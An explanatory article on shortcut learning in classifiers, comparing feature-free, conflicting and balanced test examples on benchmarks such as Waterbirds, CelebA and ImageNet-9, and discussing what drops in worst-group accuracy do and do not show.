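# Detecting shortcuts with minority-group examples: what it means for a spurious feature to be absent from a small part of the data

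## Shortcuts, groups and minority examples

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model predicts the right answer from a feature that merely tends to accompany it. For example, a model may classify photographs of animals by the scenery, or chest X-rays by the marks that a particular hospital leaves on its images. Such a model can have a high average score even though it fails where the correlation breaks. Researchers therefore look for the failure in minority examples, the small part of the data where the correlation is missing or reversed.

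The problem goes by several names. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate research communities write about shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect while mostly citing their own members, although all of them want models to use the features that matter. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic and in fact responded to signals that had nothing to do with the sums.)

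### Classifiers and how they learn

A classifier is a program that takes an input *x*, such as a photograph, and returns a label *y* from a fixed list, such as "landbird" or "waterbird". The classifiers discussed here are mostly neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values, the parameters θ. To train one, a developer collects *n* examples with their correct labels and picks a loss function ℓ, which is small when the network's output is close to the correct label and large when it is far off. An optimisation procedure then searches for the parameters that make the average loss *L*(θ) as small as possible. If *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) is the network's output for the input *x*, the average loss is

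$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell\big(f_\theta(x_1),\, y_1\big) + \dots + \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),\, y_n\big)}{n}$$

This ordinary way of training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It weights every example equally, and its formula does not take into account why a label is correct, so a model can rely on any property of the input that lowers the average loss.

Developers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training set. They use the validation set to compare versions of the model with different settings and to decide when to stop training. They keep the test set aside until the end, then use it to estimate how the finished model will do on new inputs. Usually all three are drawn at random from one pool, so a coincidental pattern that runs through the pool also runs through the test set. According to Delzer and Bender, this is why a model with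 a shortcut keeps its high accuracy through model selection and final evaluation, and loses it only in a new environment.

### Core features and spurious features

Delzer and Bender recall an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. The horse's shape is the core feature, meaning a property of the input that makes the label correct by the definition of the task. The tag is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but does not make it correct, so the correlation may not hold in other data. The rule "tag, therefore horse" is a shortcut, a learned rule that predicts the label from a spurious feature.

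Few models follow only such a rule. A network may have learned something about both tags and horses, so it is useful to know its reliance on the tag, which is how much its predictions change when the spurious feature changes and the core feature does not. To measure reliance directly, one would erase the tag from a photograph of a horse, leave the horse as it is, and measure how much the output changes.

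Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, make the same distinction in terms of stability. They treat an input as produced by core features, whose relationship to the label stays the same between training and testing, and other attributes, whose relationship to the label may change. A spurious correlation is then an association between an attribute and the label that holds in the training data but not in the test data.

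### The Waterbirds task

Shortcuts are hard to study in real photographs because nobody controls which backgrounds appear with which objects. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) therefore built Waterbirds, an image collection in which they chose the backgrounds, for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one set of photographs, using the outlines supplied with it, and pasted them onto scenes from another. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, "waterbird" and all other birds "landbird". The water backgrounds were oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds were bamboo and broadleaf forests. The label depends only on the bird, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In the training set, they placed 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

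A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. In symbols it is a pair *g* = (*y*, *a*), where *y* is the label and *a* the value of the spurious feature, and two labels with two backgrounds make four groups. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists their sizes:

| Group (*y*, *a*) | Kind | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| landbird, land | majority | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
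| landbird, water | minority | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| waterbird, land | minority | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| waterbird, water | majority | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

The spurious feature agrees with the label in majority groups, which make up most of the data, but not in minority groups. In Waterbirds, the two minority groups together contain 240 of the 4,795 training images. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, makes up 1.2% of the training set.

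These counts also show how well the background predicts the type of bird. Of the 1,241 training images with a water background, 1,057 (85%) show a waterbird. Of the 3,554 with a land background, 56 (1.6%) do. A classifier can therefore label most training images correctly from the background alone. The background doesn't help in the test set, where waterbirds make up 22% of the images on either background.

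The even split of the validation and test sets was deliberate. With a random split, the validation set of 1,199 images would have contained about 13 waterbirds on land, and a single image would have changed the accuracy on that group by nearly eight percentage points. The even split makes testing easier on Waterbirds than on most real data. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a validation set in practice would usually share the skew of the training data, and they expect choosing settings by worst-group accuracy to be harder and noisier in that case.

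### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is a weighted mean of the accuracies in the groups, and each group's weight is its share of the data. A group with 1.2% of the data can hardly move it. Researchers therefore report the accuracy of the group where the model does worst:

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of examples in group *g*, and the bracket is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The sum gives the accuracy within one group, and the minimum is the lowest accuracy across groups. Many papers express the same quantity as an error, with a maximum instead of a minimum.

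A classifier that uses only the background, answering "waterbird" when it detects water and "landbird" otherwise, would correctly classify every majority-group example in the Waterbirds training set and misclassify every minority-group example. Its average accuracy would be (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795 = 95.0%, and its worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

The same classifier would get half the test images right, because the backgrounds are evenly spread in the test set. But its average accuracy would still be 95% if calculated the way published Waterbirds averages are. Sagawa and colleagues compute the test accuracy of each group and weight the groups by their shares of the skewed training set, so the average describes accuracy on data like the training data, not the proportion of test images classified correctly.

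*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracy in each group for a network trained with ERM. The next table compares these figures with those of the imaginary background classifier. The row that counts every test image once is calculated from the group sizes.

| Test accuracy | Background only | ERM network (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| landbirds on land | 100% | 99.3% |
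| landbirds on water | 0% | 73.3% |
| waterbirds on land | 0% | 72.6% |
| waterbirds on water | 100% | 96.3% |
| average, weighted as in training | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| average, each test image counted once | 50.0% | 85.9% |
| worst group | 0% | 72.6% |

The two classifiers differ by about two points in average accuracy but by more than seventy in worst-group accuracy. The trained network has clearly learned a good deal about birds, since it classifies most waterbirds in forests correctly, but its accuracy on them is still about 24 points lower than on waterbirds at sea.

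Two trained networks with the same average accuracy can differ widely in worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues and Sagawa and colleagues both report an average of 97.3% for their ERM networks on Waterbirds, but worst-group accuracies of 72.6% and 60.0% respectively. Both teams started from the same type of network, but Liu and colleagues chose their settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, while Sagawa and colleagues trained until their network classified every training image correctly, including the minority images. The 12.6-point gap hardly affects the average because a group with 1.2% of the weight adds only about 0.15 of a point.

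All tests with minority examples rest on the idea that where the shortcut doesn't help, a model's accuracy must come from something else it has learned. A classifier that recognizes birds and one that recognizes only forests give the same answer for a sparrow in a forest, so a correct answer doesn't show which classifier produced it. For a gull in a forest, they give different answers. The 56 training images of waterbirds on land, and the 642 in the test set, matter far more than their number suggests because they belong to the few kinds of image on which the two classifiers disagree.

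Worst-group accuracy has become the standard metric in this field. Yang and colleagues describe it as the gold standard of earlier work, but note that raising it can lower other important measures, such as precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) in the worst case. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still uses it as the primary metric. However, worst-group accuracy depends entirely on which groups are listed. A model that scores excellently on it over the four groups of Waterbirds may still follow another shortcut that cuts across all four, and this metric would not detect it.

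### The CelebA task

The second standard task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Sagawa and colleagues used hair colour (blond or not blond) as the label and gender (recorded in CelebA as male or female) as the spurious feature. According to *Mind the GAP*, the training set contains 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men.

Gender helps less here than the background does in Waterbirds. A classifier that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right only 55% of the time, while one that never answered "blond" would be right 85% of the time. Gender is still useful alongside the hair itself, because 24% of the women in the training set are blond and only 2% of the men are. A network that uses this will lean towards "not blond" when it is unsure about a man. Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM had an average accuracy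 of 94.8% on this task and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

A "minority" group is one whose label and spurious feature are mismatched, which usually but not always means that it has few examples. In these data, Liu and colleagues count blond men and women who are not blond as minority groups, because women are blond more often than men. But women who are not blond are the largest of the four groups, with 44% of the training images. The network that Liu and colleagues trained with ERM was right on 95.1% of the women who are not blond and 47.2% of the blond men, so it did poorly on the group that is both mismatched and rare.

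The division is even harder with more than two labels. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is the presence of a word such as "never" or "nothing", which contradictions often contain. Three labels, each with and without such a word, make six groups, and Liu and colleagues considered it unclear how to sort them into majority and minority. Worst-group accuracy can still be computed without this sorting.

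CelebA also shows that the task determines which feature is core. When the classifier predicts hair colour, hair colour is the core feature and gender is the spurious cue. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reverses these roles by having the classifier predict gender, with hair colour as the spurious cue.

Both tasks are still in use. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests its method on Waterbirds and CelebA, as well as a set of coloured digits and a set of online comments.

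### Known and unknown spurious features

Computing worst-group accuracy requires knowing the group of every test example. For Waterbirds, the groups are readily available because the people who pasted the birds also recorded the backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues also assume that every training example comes with an input, a label and a group. The training procedure can use the group, but the network never receives it as an input. This is the easier case, in which someone has already suspected a particular feature and labelled it.

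In the other situation, there are no group labels. Sometimes they are too expensive to collect. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier for toxic online comments can use mentions of certain demographic groups as a shortcut, and an annotator would have to mark every such mention in every comment. Sometimes nobody has thought of the feature, as with the hospital marks on the X-rays before anyone examined what the model was using. Delzer and Bender argue that group labels are rarely available in practice and that annotating by hand is often infeasible. Without labels, a tester first has to find the likely minority examples, for instance among the mistakes of a model trained for that purpose.

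Many methods fall between the two. *Optimal Transport Reweighting* sorts the methods it compares by whether they use group labels from the training data, the validation data or both. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (Li, Liu and Hu, 2023) separates the case where a small validation set has group labels from the case where no data has them. Labelling only a small validation set saves most of the labour of annotation. But a person has to suspect that backgrounds are a shortcut before they can label them, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users of their own method must still be aware of the spurious correlation and define the groups accordingly.

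## Three meanings of "absent"

Before sorting examples into groups, a tester has to decide what it means for a spurious feature to be absent. Suppose a classifier has learned the rule "water, therefore waterbird". The tester could show it a gull on a blank background, a gull in a forest, or a collection of photographs in which every kind of bird appears on water as often as on land. In each case, the model can no longer rely on water to identify the bird, but its score can differ greatly from one case to another.

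### Feature-free examples, conflicting examples and balanced subsets

A feature-free example is one whose input does not contain the spurious feature. The gull on a blank background is feature-free because the picture shows neither water nor land.

A conflicting example contains the feature, but the feature points to a wrong label. The gull in a forest is conflicting. To make "points to" exact, *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) uses a measure of dependence *B*(*y*, *a*) between a label *y* and a value *a* of the spurious feature. A pair with *B* above 1 is aligned with the bias, and a pair with *B* below 1 conflicts with it. One simple measure with this threshold is the ratio

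$$B(y,a) = \frac{P(y,a)}{P(y)\,P(a)}$$

which compares how often the label and the value occur together with how often they would do so by chance. In the Waterbirds training set, this ratio is 3.67 for waterbirds on water, 1.28 for landbirds on land, 0.19 for landbirds on water and 0.07 for waterbirds on land.

A ratio below 1 is a weak condition for counting an example as conflicting, because the feature can make the correct label less likely and still leave it the best guess. In the CelebA hair-colour task, the ratio is 0.89 for women who are not blond, so they count as conflicting. But for someone who knew only a person's gender, the best guess for every woman would be "not blond", which is correct for these women.

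A balanced subset is a set of examples in which the spurious feature occurs but doesn't help predict the label, so that *P*(*y* | *a*) = *P*(*y*) for every value *a*. This is a property of the set, not of any single photograph. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) describes the same condition with a parameter ρ. In its model of biased sampling, the average value of the spurious feature within a class is proportional to 2ρ − 1, so at ρ = 0.5 the average is zero and the feature is uncorrelated with the label.

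A balanced subset usually contains many conflicting examples. With two labels and two equally common backgrounds, half of the examples conflict and the other half belong to the majority groups. With nine labels and a background drawn at random from the nine classes, eight of every nine examples have the background of another class.

### One model under all the conditions

A small model shows how much the choice matters. Let the label *y* be −1 or +1, and let the spurious feature *a* also be −1 or +1, or 0 when it is missing. The model computes a score

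$$s = y + 2a + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. The term *y* + ε is the model's imperfect reading of the core feature, and ε is standard normal noise. When *y* = +1, the model is right if 1 + 2*a* + ε is above zero. This happens with probability Φ(1 + 2*a*), where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below *t*. The case *y* = −1 is a mirror image.

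The next table gives the accuracy of this model, a model that puts a weight of only 0.5 on *a*, and a model that ignores *a*.

| Test examples | Value of *a* | Weight 2 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| majority | *a* = *y* | 99.9% | 93.3% | 84.1% |
| feature-free | *a* = 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| conflicting | *a* = −*y* | 15.9% | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| balanced subset | *a* random | 57.9% | 81.2% | 84.1% |

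All three models score 84.1% on feature-free examples, because a weight has no effect when it multiplies zero. A tester who measured only this accuracy could not tell a model that relies heavily on the shortcut from one that ignores it. The tester could tell them apart by also measuring accuracy on the majority, which is 15.7 points higher for the model with weight 2, 9.2 points higher for the model with weight 0.5, and the same for the model with weight 0.

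Conflicting examples distinguish the models without any comparison, at least here, where all three use the core feature equally well. They also produce a much larger fall, 84 points for the model with weight 2, because the spurious feature now pushes the score in the wrong direction instead of just failing to help.

The balanced subset is less sensitive to use of the spurious feature than the conflicting examples are. On conflicting examples, the model with weight 0.5 scores 15 points below the model that does not use *a*, but the gap is only 2.9 points on the balanced subset because the first model does better on the half where the feature agrees with the label. Scoring the two halves of a balanced test set separately is therefore more informative than reporting one average.

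Ordinary training could well produce a weight of 2. If *a* agrees with the label in a share *p* of the training examples and both labels are equally common, the most accurate weight is ½ ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This equals 2 when *p* is 98.2%. Delzer and Bender used 98% in the symmetric versions of their data sets, which gives 1.95. With 98.2% agreement, the model with weight 2 is right on 98.4% of examples like those it was trained on, and the model that ignores *a* is still right on 84.1%.

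### What common benchmarks contain

Every Waterbirds image has a water or land background, so the minority examples are conflicting and never feature-free. Worst-group accuracy on this task is therefore normally accuracy on a conflicting group. The test set as a whole is a balanced subset because its backgrounds are evenly split. CelebA has no feature-free examples either, since it records every person as male or female.

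In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark called ImageNet-9 that covers all the conditions. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, and grouped them into nine broad classes such as dog, vehicle and insect. They then cut out the objects and placed them on new backgrounds.

| Version of ImageNet-9 | Background behind the object | Condition |
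|---|---|---|
| Mixed-Same | from a random image of the same class | majority |
| Only-FG | black | feature-free |
| Mixed-Next | from the next class in a fixed order | conflicting |
| Mixed-Rand | from a random class | balanced subset |

In one example, a network labelled a photograph as an insect both before and after the insect was removed. It failed when the insect was placed on a black background or on a background from the next class.

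Mixed-Same is needed because cutting and pasting itself lowers accuracy. After training on the nine classes, ResNet-50, a widely used image network, scored 96.3% on the original photographs, 89.9% on Mixed-Same and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand. The first drop, of 6.4 points, mostly reflects rough edges and other traces of editing, since the backgrounds in Mixed-Same still match the class. A tester who compared Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would attribute a loss of 20.7 points to the background, when the fair figure is the 14.3-point difference between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand.

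Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on Mixed-Rand, where the background is unrelated to the label. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that contained the right object, much like the flat column for weight 0. Compared with a network trained on the original photographs, it scored 22.3 points higher on Mixed-Next and 17.3 points higher on Mixed-Rand, but lower on the original photographs. The two gains are similar partly because eight out of nine random backgrounds are of the wrong class. *OAMixer* (2022), which tests a new component for image networks on this benchmark, also reports that results on Only-FG and Mixed-Next follow the same trend as those on Mixed-Rand. So these test sets can rank two networks the same way by how much they depend on backgrounds, even though the accuracies differ.

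*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026), a newer benchmark, measures absence and conflict separately by testing 35 networks on objects from ImageNet. With the object on a black, white or noisy background, accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. With the object pasted onto natural scenes, accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower on the worst-matching scenes than on the best-matching ones. These ranges don't show how much more a conflicting background hurts than a missing one, because the first drop is measured from unedited photographs and the second is measured between edited images.

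A black background may also not be equivalent to no background. In the score model, *a* = 0 has no effect by construction, but a real network's training data rarely includes objects on black, so the black may affect its output. Bersch and colleagues found little difference between their three neutral backgrounds, so the explanation is unlikely to be something specific to black, although all three still differ from an ordinary photograph.

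### Removing a cue and reversing it

Whether researchers remove a cue or reverse it can decide what they conclude about a network. Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, for example a boat's outline with a chair's texture. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to name the texture, while people tended to name the shape, and many researchers concluded that such networks are biased towards texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead suppressed one cue at a time. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the local shape of objects, the network kept only 28% and people kept 76%.

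These findings don't have to contradict each other. The score model with weight 2 keeps 84% of its majority accuracy when *a* is missing, so one could say that it doesn't depend much on *a*. But its predictions also agree with *a* in 84% of conflicting examples, so one could call it biased towards *a*. Reversing a cue tests which of two conflicting cues has more influence on the prediction, while removing it tests how accurate the model is without it.

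Burgert and colleagues also object to the conflicting images. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which strengthened it, and it included pieces of outline and colour. But by their measure, the smoothing filter they used for their own images left about 52% of the texture in place, so the 80% figure is for weakened rather than absent texture.

### When absence is itself a cue

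Many features are either present or absent. In MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, the feature is a negation word in the second sentence. Sagawa and colleagues give contradictions without negation words, which look feature-free, as an example of a group on which a model that uses negation words to predict contradiction would do badly. Their smallest group consists of conflicting pairs, in which the second sentence has a negation word but follows from the first. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs are in this group.

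Mulchandani and Kim (2025), however, point out in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* that if contradiction is correlated with negation words, the other two labels, entailment and neutral, are correlated with their absence. A missing negation word is then weak evidence against contradiction.

Counts from a similar task show how weakly the absence of a negation word predicts the label. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, studied FEVER, in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In the training set, the evidence refutes 23.5% of all claims, 86.3% of those with a negation word and 17.1% of those without one. A negation word multiplies the odds of "refuted" by about 20, while its absence reduces them by only about a third. By the ratio defined earlier, a refuted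 claim without a negation word scores 0.73 and counts as conflicting, even though nothing in its text points to a wrong label.

The effect of absence also depends on the label. Chen and colleagues report accuracies for networks trained with the method of Liu and colleagues, which gives extra weight to training examples that a first network got wrong. On refuted claims, accuracy was 93.8% with a negation word and 79.9% without. On supported claims, it was 50.5% with a negation word and 94.7% without. Claims without negation words are a minority group for one label and a majority group for the other, so a tester who pooled them all as "feature-free" would mix minority and majority examples.

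For such features, the row *a* = 0 of the score model applies only if absence is neutral, meaning that *P*(*y* | absent) = *P*(*y*) in the training data. Otherwise it is safer to treat absence as another value of the feature and look at both kinds of mismatch. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) does this when it searches for spurious cues in a model's mistakes. It counts an error as informative if the model rejects a positive example that lacks the cue or accepts a negative example that has it.

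Whether a feature counts as absent also depends on how people detect it. To detect negation, Sagawa and colleagues look for four words ("nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing"), while Chen and colleagues look for 17, including "not", "only" and "fails". A sentence whose only negation word is "not" therefore counts as having no negation under the first list but not under the second.

### Features that come in degrees

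Some features have no natural boundary between present and absent. Delzer and Bender added a watermark to face photographs and made it more opaque on most smiling faces than on most unsmiling ones. Opacity ran from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid), and they split the images into two groups at 0.5. A watermark of opacity 0.45 is clearly visible but falls into the "transparent" group.

This cut affects the measured accuracy. Suppose the watermark enters the score model as *a* = 2 × opacity − 1, so that a solid mark gives +1 and an invisible one gives −1. On unsmiling faces, the model is right 78.8% of the time when the opacity is 0.55 and 15.9% of the time when it is 1, though both kinds of face belong to the same minority group. If opacities in that group are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, accuracy on the group is 50%, although the model's reliance on the watermark has not changed. The same model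 can therefore get quite different results on two data sets with the same group labels.

An invisible watermark is the strongest sign in these data that a face is unsmiling. The neutral point, where the watermark favours neither label, is near the middle of its range, where anyone can see the mark.

Real networks respond to such differences in degree. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) took the images with conflicting shape and texture, made the background white, and then gradually restored the background's texture. The network's preference for texture rose linearly as the background came closer to the original. The choice of background also matters. For 87.5% of their objects, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made the network predict the background's class.

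Conflicts are harder to grade when the feature has no physical scale such as opacity. Bersch and colleagues measured the distance between two classes by comparing their final-layer weights in ten trained classifiers and averaging the results. Accuracy fell steadily as this distance grew, but distances from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, gave a different curve. For a minority of backgrounds, accuracy rose with distance. A claim that one image conflicts more than another therefore needs to specify the scale.

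### Several features and several classes

An example can lack one spurious feature and still contain another. Mulchandani and Kim note that in Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes chosen for their strong spurious features, photographs of skis and of dog sleds both tend to contain snow, people, trees and hills. A photograph of skis without snow may still contain trees and people.

Suppose the score model has two spurious features with equal weight, so that the score is *y* + 2*a* + 2*b* + ε, and *b* always agrees with the label. If *a* is missing, the model is right 99.9% of the time and seems not to need *a*. If *a* is reversed, the model is right 84.1% of the time, the same as a model that uses only the core feature. Both results are misleadingly reassuring, because *b* makes up for the loss. "Feature-free" must therefore mean free of one named feature, with the others either removed or balanced.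 Delzer and Bender acknowledge that they consider one spurious feature at a time, although several may be active.

Removing something can create a new cue. Xiao and colleagues blacked out a rectangle covering the object in some images, leaving only the background. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds still classified about 23% of these images correctly, where guessing would give 11%. They attribute this to the size of the rectangle, which shows roughly how large the object was.

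A feature can also be spurious for one class and core for another, as Delzer and Bender point out when they discuss a method that erases a feature for all classes at once. In a classifier with the labels "dog", "car" and "beach", sand is spurious for "dog" if many of the dogs were photographed by the sea. A photograph of a dog on a lawn is then a fair test of whether the classifier relies on sand. But sand is part of what makes the label "beach" correct, so a beach photograph without sand doesn't test reliance on a spurious feature. A tester therefore has to decide separately for each class which examples are feature-free or conflicting.

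### A definition by conditional independence

The definition of a spurious feature used so far, that it predicts the label without making it correct, relies on someone's understanding of the task. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a statistical one. They study models that look at numerical features of an optimisation problem and predict which algorithm will solve it best. They split the input into two parts, *z*<sub>core</sub> and *z*<sub>spurious</sub>, and require that

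$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \;\text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \;\text{ in deployment}$$

Here ⊥ means "is independent of", a stroke through it means "is not independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". Even when the core feature is known, the spurious feature helps predict the label during training but not during deployment.

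This adds a reference to the core feature. The spurious feature must provide information about the label that the core feature doesn't, so correlation with the label is not enough. In the score model, *a* contributes ± ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) to the log-odds of the label, which is zero only at *p* = 0.5. The deployment condition therefore holds in this model exactly when the deployment data form a balanced subset.

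Under this definition, whether a feature is spurious also depends on where people will use the model. If a network recognizes birds poorly, and gulls live near water in the place where it is deployed, the background still helps there and is not spurious. Xiao and colleagues similarly note that humans also use the background, and may need it when an object is blurred.

However, the definition fails on Waterbirds if applied literally. The bird completely determines the label, so once the bird is known, the background adds no information about the label, even in the training data, and the first condition does not hold. The same happens wherever core features are fully predictive, as Mulchandani and Kim assume. The definition fits these tasks only if *z*<sub>core</sub> stands for the information the network extracts from the bird, including any errors, as *y* + ε does in the score model.

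Neither condition involves absence, and Tanaka and colleagues test for shortcuts without removing anything. Some optimisation algorithms only compare values to see which is larger, so stretching the scale of the values doesn't change how the algorithms behave, but it does change many of the features the model receives. A model with all the features had an *R*² of 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones (1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average). A model restricted to features that stretching cannot change scored 0.45 on both.

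## What a drop in accuracy on minority examples shows

The network that Liu and colleagues trained on CelebA with ERM gave the right answer for 89.1% of blond women and 47.2% of blond men. It is tempting to conclude that it relies on gender. But the two figures only show that it does worse on one group than on another, and getting from there to reliance takes an argument with four premises:

1. The minority examples lack the suspected feature, or contain it with a value that points to a wrong label.
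2. Their core features are as easy to read as those in the comparison group.
3. Nothing else that affects the model differs between the two groups.
4. The model did not train on these examples.

If all four hold, only the suspected feature can explain the drop, so the model must rely on it. Any of them can fail, and testers can often check only some of them.

### Wrong labels

When a small fraction of a large group is mislabelled as belonging to a minority group, those mistakes can make up much of the minority group. Suppose the CelebA training counts given earlier are correct, and annotators then wrongly recorded 1% of the people without blond hair as blond. The group recorded as blond men would contain 1,387 men who are blond and 669 who are not. A classifier that always identified hair colour correctly would score only 67.5% on this group, but 97.0% on the group recorded as blond women,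 which would contain 22,880 correct labels and 716 mistakes. The gap would be almost 30 points even though the classifier doesn't use gender.

The remedy is to check the labels for both the class and the suspected feature by hand, which is feasible because the groups that matter most are small. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on ChestX-ray14, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Its labels come from radiologists' written reports, and nobody verified them image by image. The study therefore repeated its main test on a second collection, in which a radiologist had outlined each case of the disease on the image.

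### Harder examples

A model may also do worse on minority examples because their core features are harder to detect or because their label is rare. In CelebA, only 15% of the training images show blond people, so a network makes fewer errors if it predicts "not blond" when uncertain, whatever the person's gender. Comparing groups within one class removes the effect of label rarity.

| Test accuracy (Liu and colleagues) | Women | Men | Women minus men |
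|---|---|---|---|
| blond | 89.1% | 47.2% | +41.9 points |
| not blond | 95.1% | 99.3% | −4.2 points |

The network's average accuracy is 95.6%, which is 48.4 points above its accuracy on blond men. But its accuracy on blond women is also 6.5 points below the average, even though their gender favours the correct answer. A misleading gender cue can't explain those 6.5 points, which are probably due to the rarity of the blond label. The gap between blond men and blond women excludes them and is 41.9 points.

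The gap between a group's accuracy and the average also depends on the relative sizes of the groups in the test set. If all four groups were equally large, the same network would average 82.7%, and blond men would be only 35.5 points below that. The gap between blond women and blond men would still be 41.9 points.

Among people who are not blond, the network called 4.9% of the women blond but only 0.7% of the men, a sevenfold difference. This further suggests that the network treats being a woman as evidence for blond hair, which would lead it both to miss blond men and to mistake other women for blondes. Difficulty recognising blond men, for instance because short hair shows less colour, would explain only the first kind of error. The gap of 4.2 points looks small mainly because accuracies near 100% leave little room for a difference. On the scale of the score model, these accuracies correspond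 to women scoring higher than men by about 1.3 standard deviations of the noise among blond people and 0.8 among the rest.

However, people with the same label can have different hair. If the men in both classes have somewhat darker hair than the women, a network that uses only hair could produce both gaps.

A control model helps here. The tester trains a second network in the same way, but on data in which the correlation does not hold, and tests both on the same images. If the control also does much worse on blond men, their images are hard for reasons unrelated to the correlation. With *A* for accuracy, the part of the gap that the correlation explains is

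$$(A_{\text{women}} - A_{\text{men}})_{\text{suspect}} - (A_{\text{women}} - A_{\text{men}})_{\text{control}}$$

where all four accuracies are for blond people.

Mulchandani and Kim made such a comparison with a classifier that predicts gender. When they chose training images in which nobody wore glasses, the network did well on women with glasses. When 10% of the men in the training set wore glasses and none of the women did, accuracy on women with glasses fell significantly. The test images were no harder than before, so the change in the training set must have caused the drop.

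A control network needs training data without the correlation, and such data may be scarce. Discarding majority examples until the groups are equal in size can remove the correlation, but in CelebA this would leave at most 1,387 images per group. The control would then have much less training data, which might partly explain any difference between the two networks.

### Other differences between the groups

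Groups that differ in the suspected feature often differ in something else too, so a drop in accuracy on one group may have a different cause. For example, earlier studies had found that classifiers detect pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, better in one sex than in the other. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on X-rays. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined the gap in CheXpert, a collection of X-rays in which drains are more common in one sex. With the natural mix of images, performance differed significantly between the sexes (p < 0.001). After the researchers balanced the data by the presence of drains, they found no significant difference (p > 0.1), and concluded that the drains had caused a large part of the gap.

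Matching the groups controls for differences that someone has thought of and recorded. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure*, for example, sampled the same combinations of finding and label for every demographic group, so that a difference in the mix of diseases could not be mistaken for a demographic gap.

Editing examples controls for differences that nobody has recorded. The tester takes one example, changes only the suspected feature, and compares the model's outputs before and after. If the edit is clean, every other property stays the same, including how easy the core feature is to read, so two of the premises hold by construction. Since pasting alone lowers accuracy, as it did in ImageNet-9, the tester should compare two edited versions, such as a bird pasted onto water and the same bird pasted onto land.

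### Examples from the training set

Training a network on the test examples usually hides a drop in accuracy, because the network can memorise those examples and classify them correctly without learning the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds network, for example, classified all its training images correctly, so testing it on them would have shown no drop.

The remedy is to test on examples that the developer kept out of training, which is easy for people who train their own models. For an outside auditor who doesn't know what a model was trained on, newly collected or edited examples are safer than a public test set.

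### What the different measures capture

The next table shows the main measures researchers use to summarise group accuracies, for the CelebA network and for an imaginary network that ignores gender. The imaginary network is right on 68.15% of blond people and 97.2% of the others, which are the averages of the real network's accuracies on women and men. All weighted figures use the group sizes in the training set.

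| Measure | ERM network | Network that ignores gender |
|---|---|---|
| average accuracy | 95.6% | 92.9% |
| worst-group accuracy | 47.2% | 68.2% |
| minority-group accuracy, all examples pooled | 94.2% | 96.6% |
| minority-group accuracy, mean of the two groups | 71.2% | 82.7% |
| average group accuracy | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| unbiased accuracy gap | 12.9 points | 10.2 points |
| blond men called "not blond" | 52.8% | 31.9% |
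| gap between blond women and blond men | 41.9 points | 0 points |

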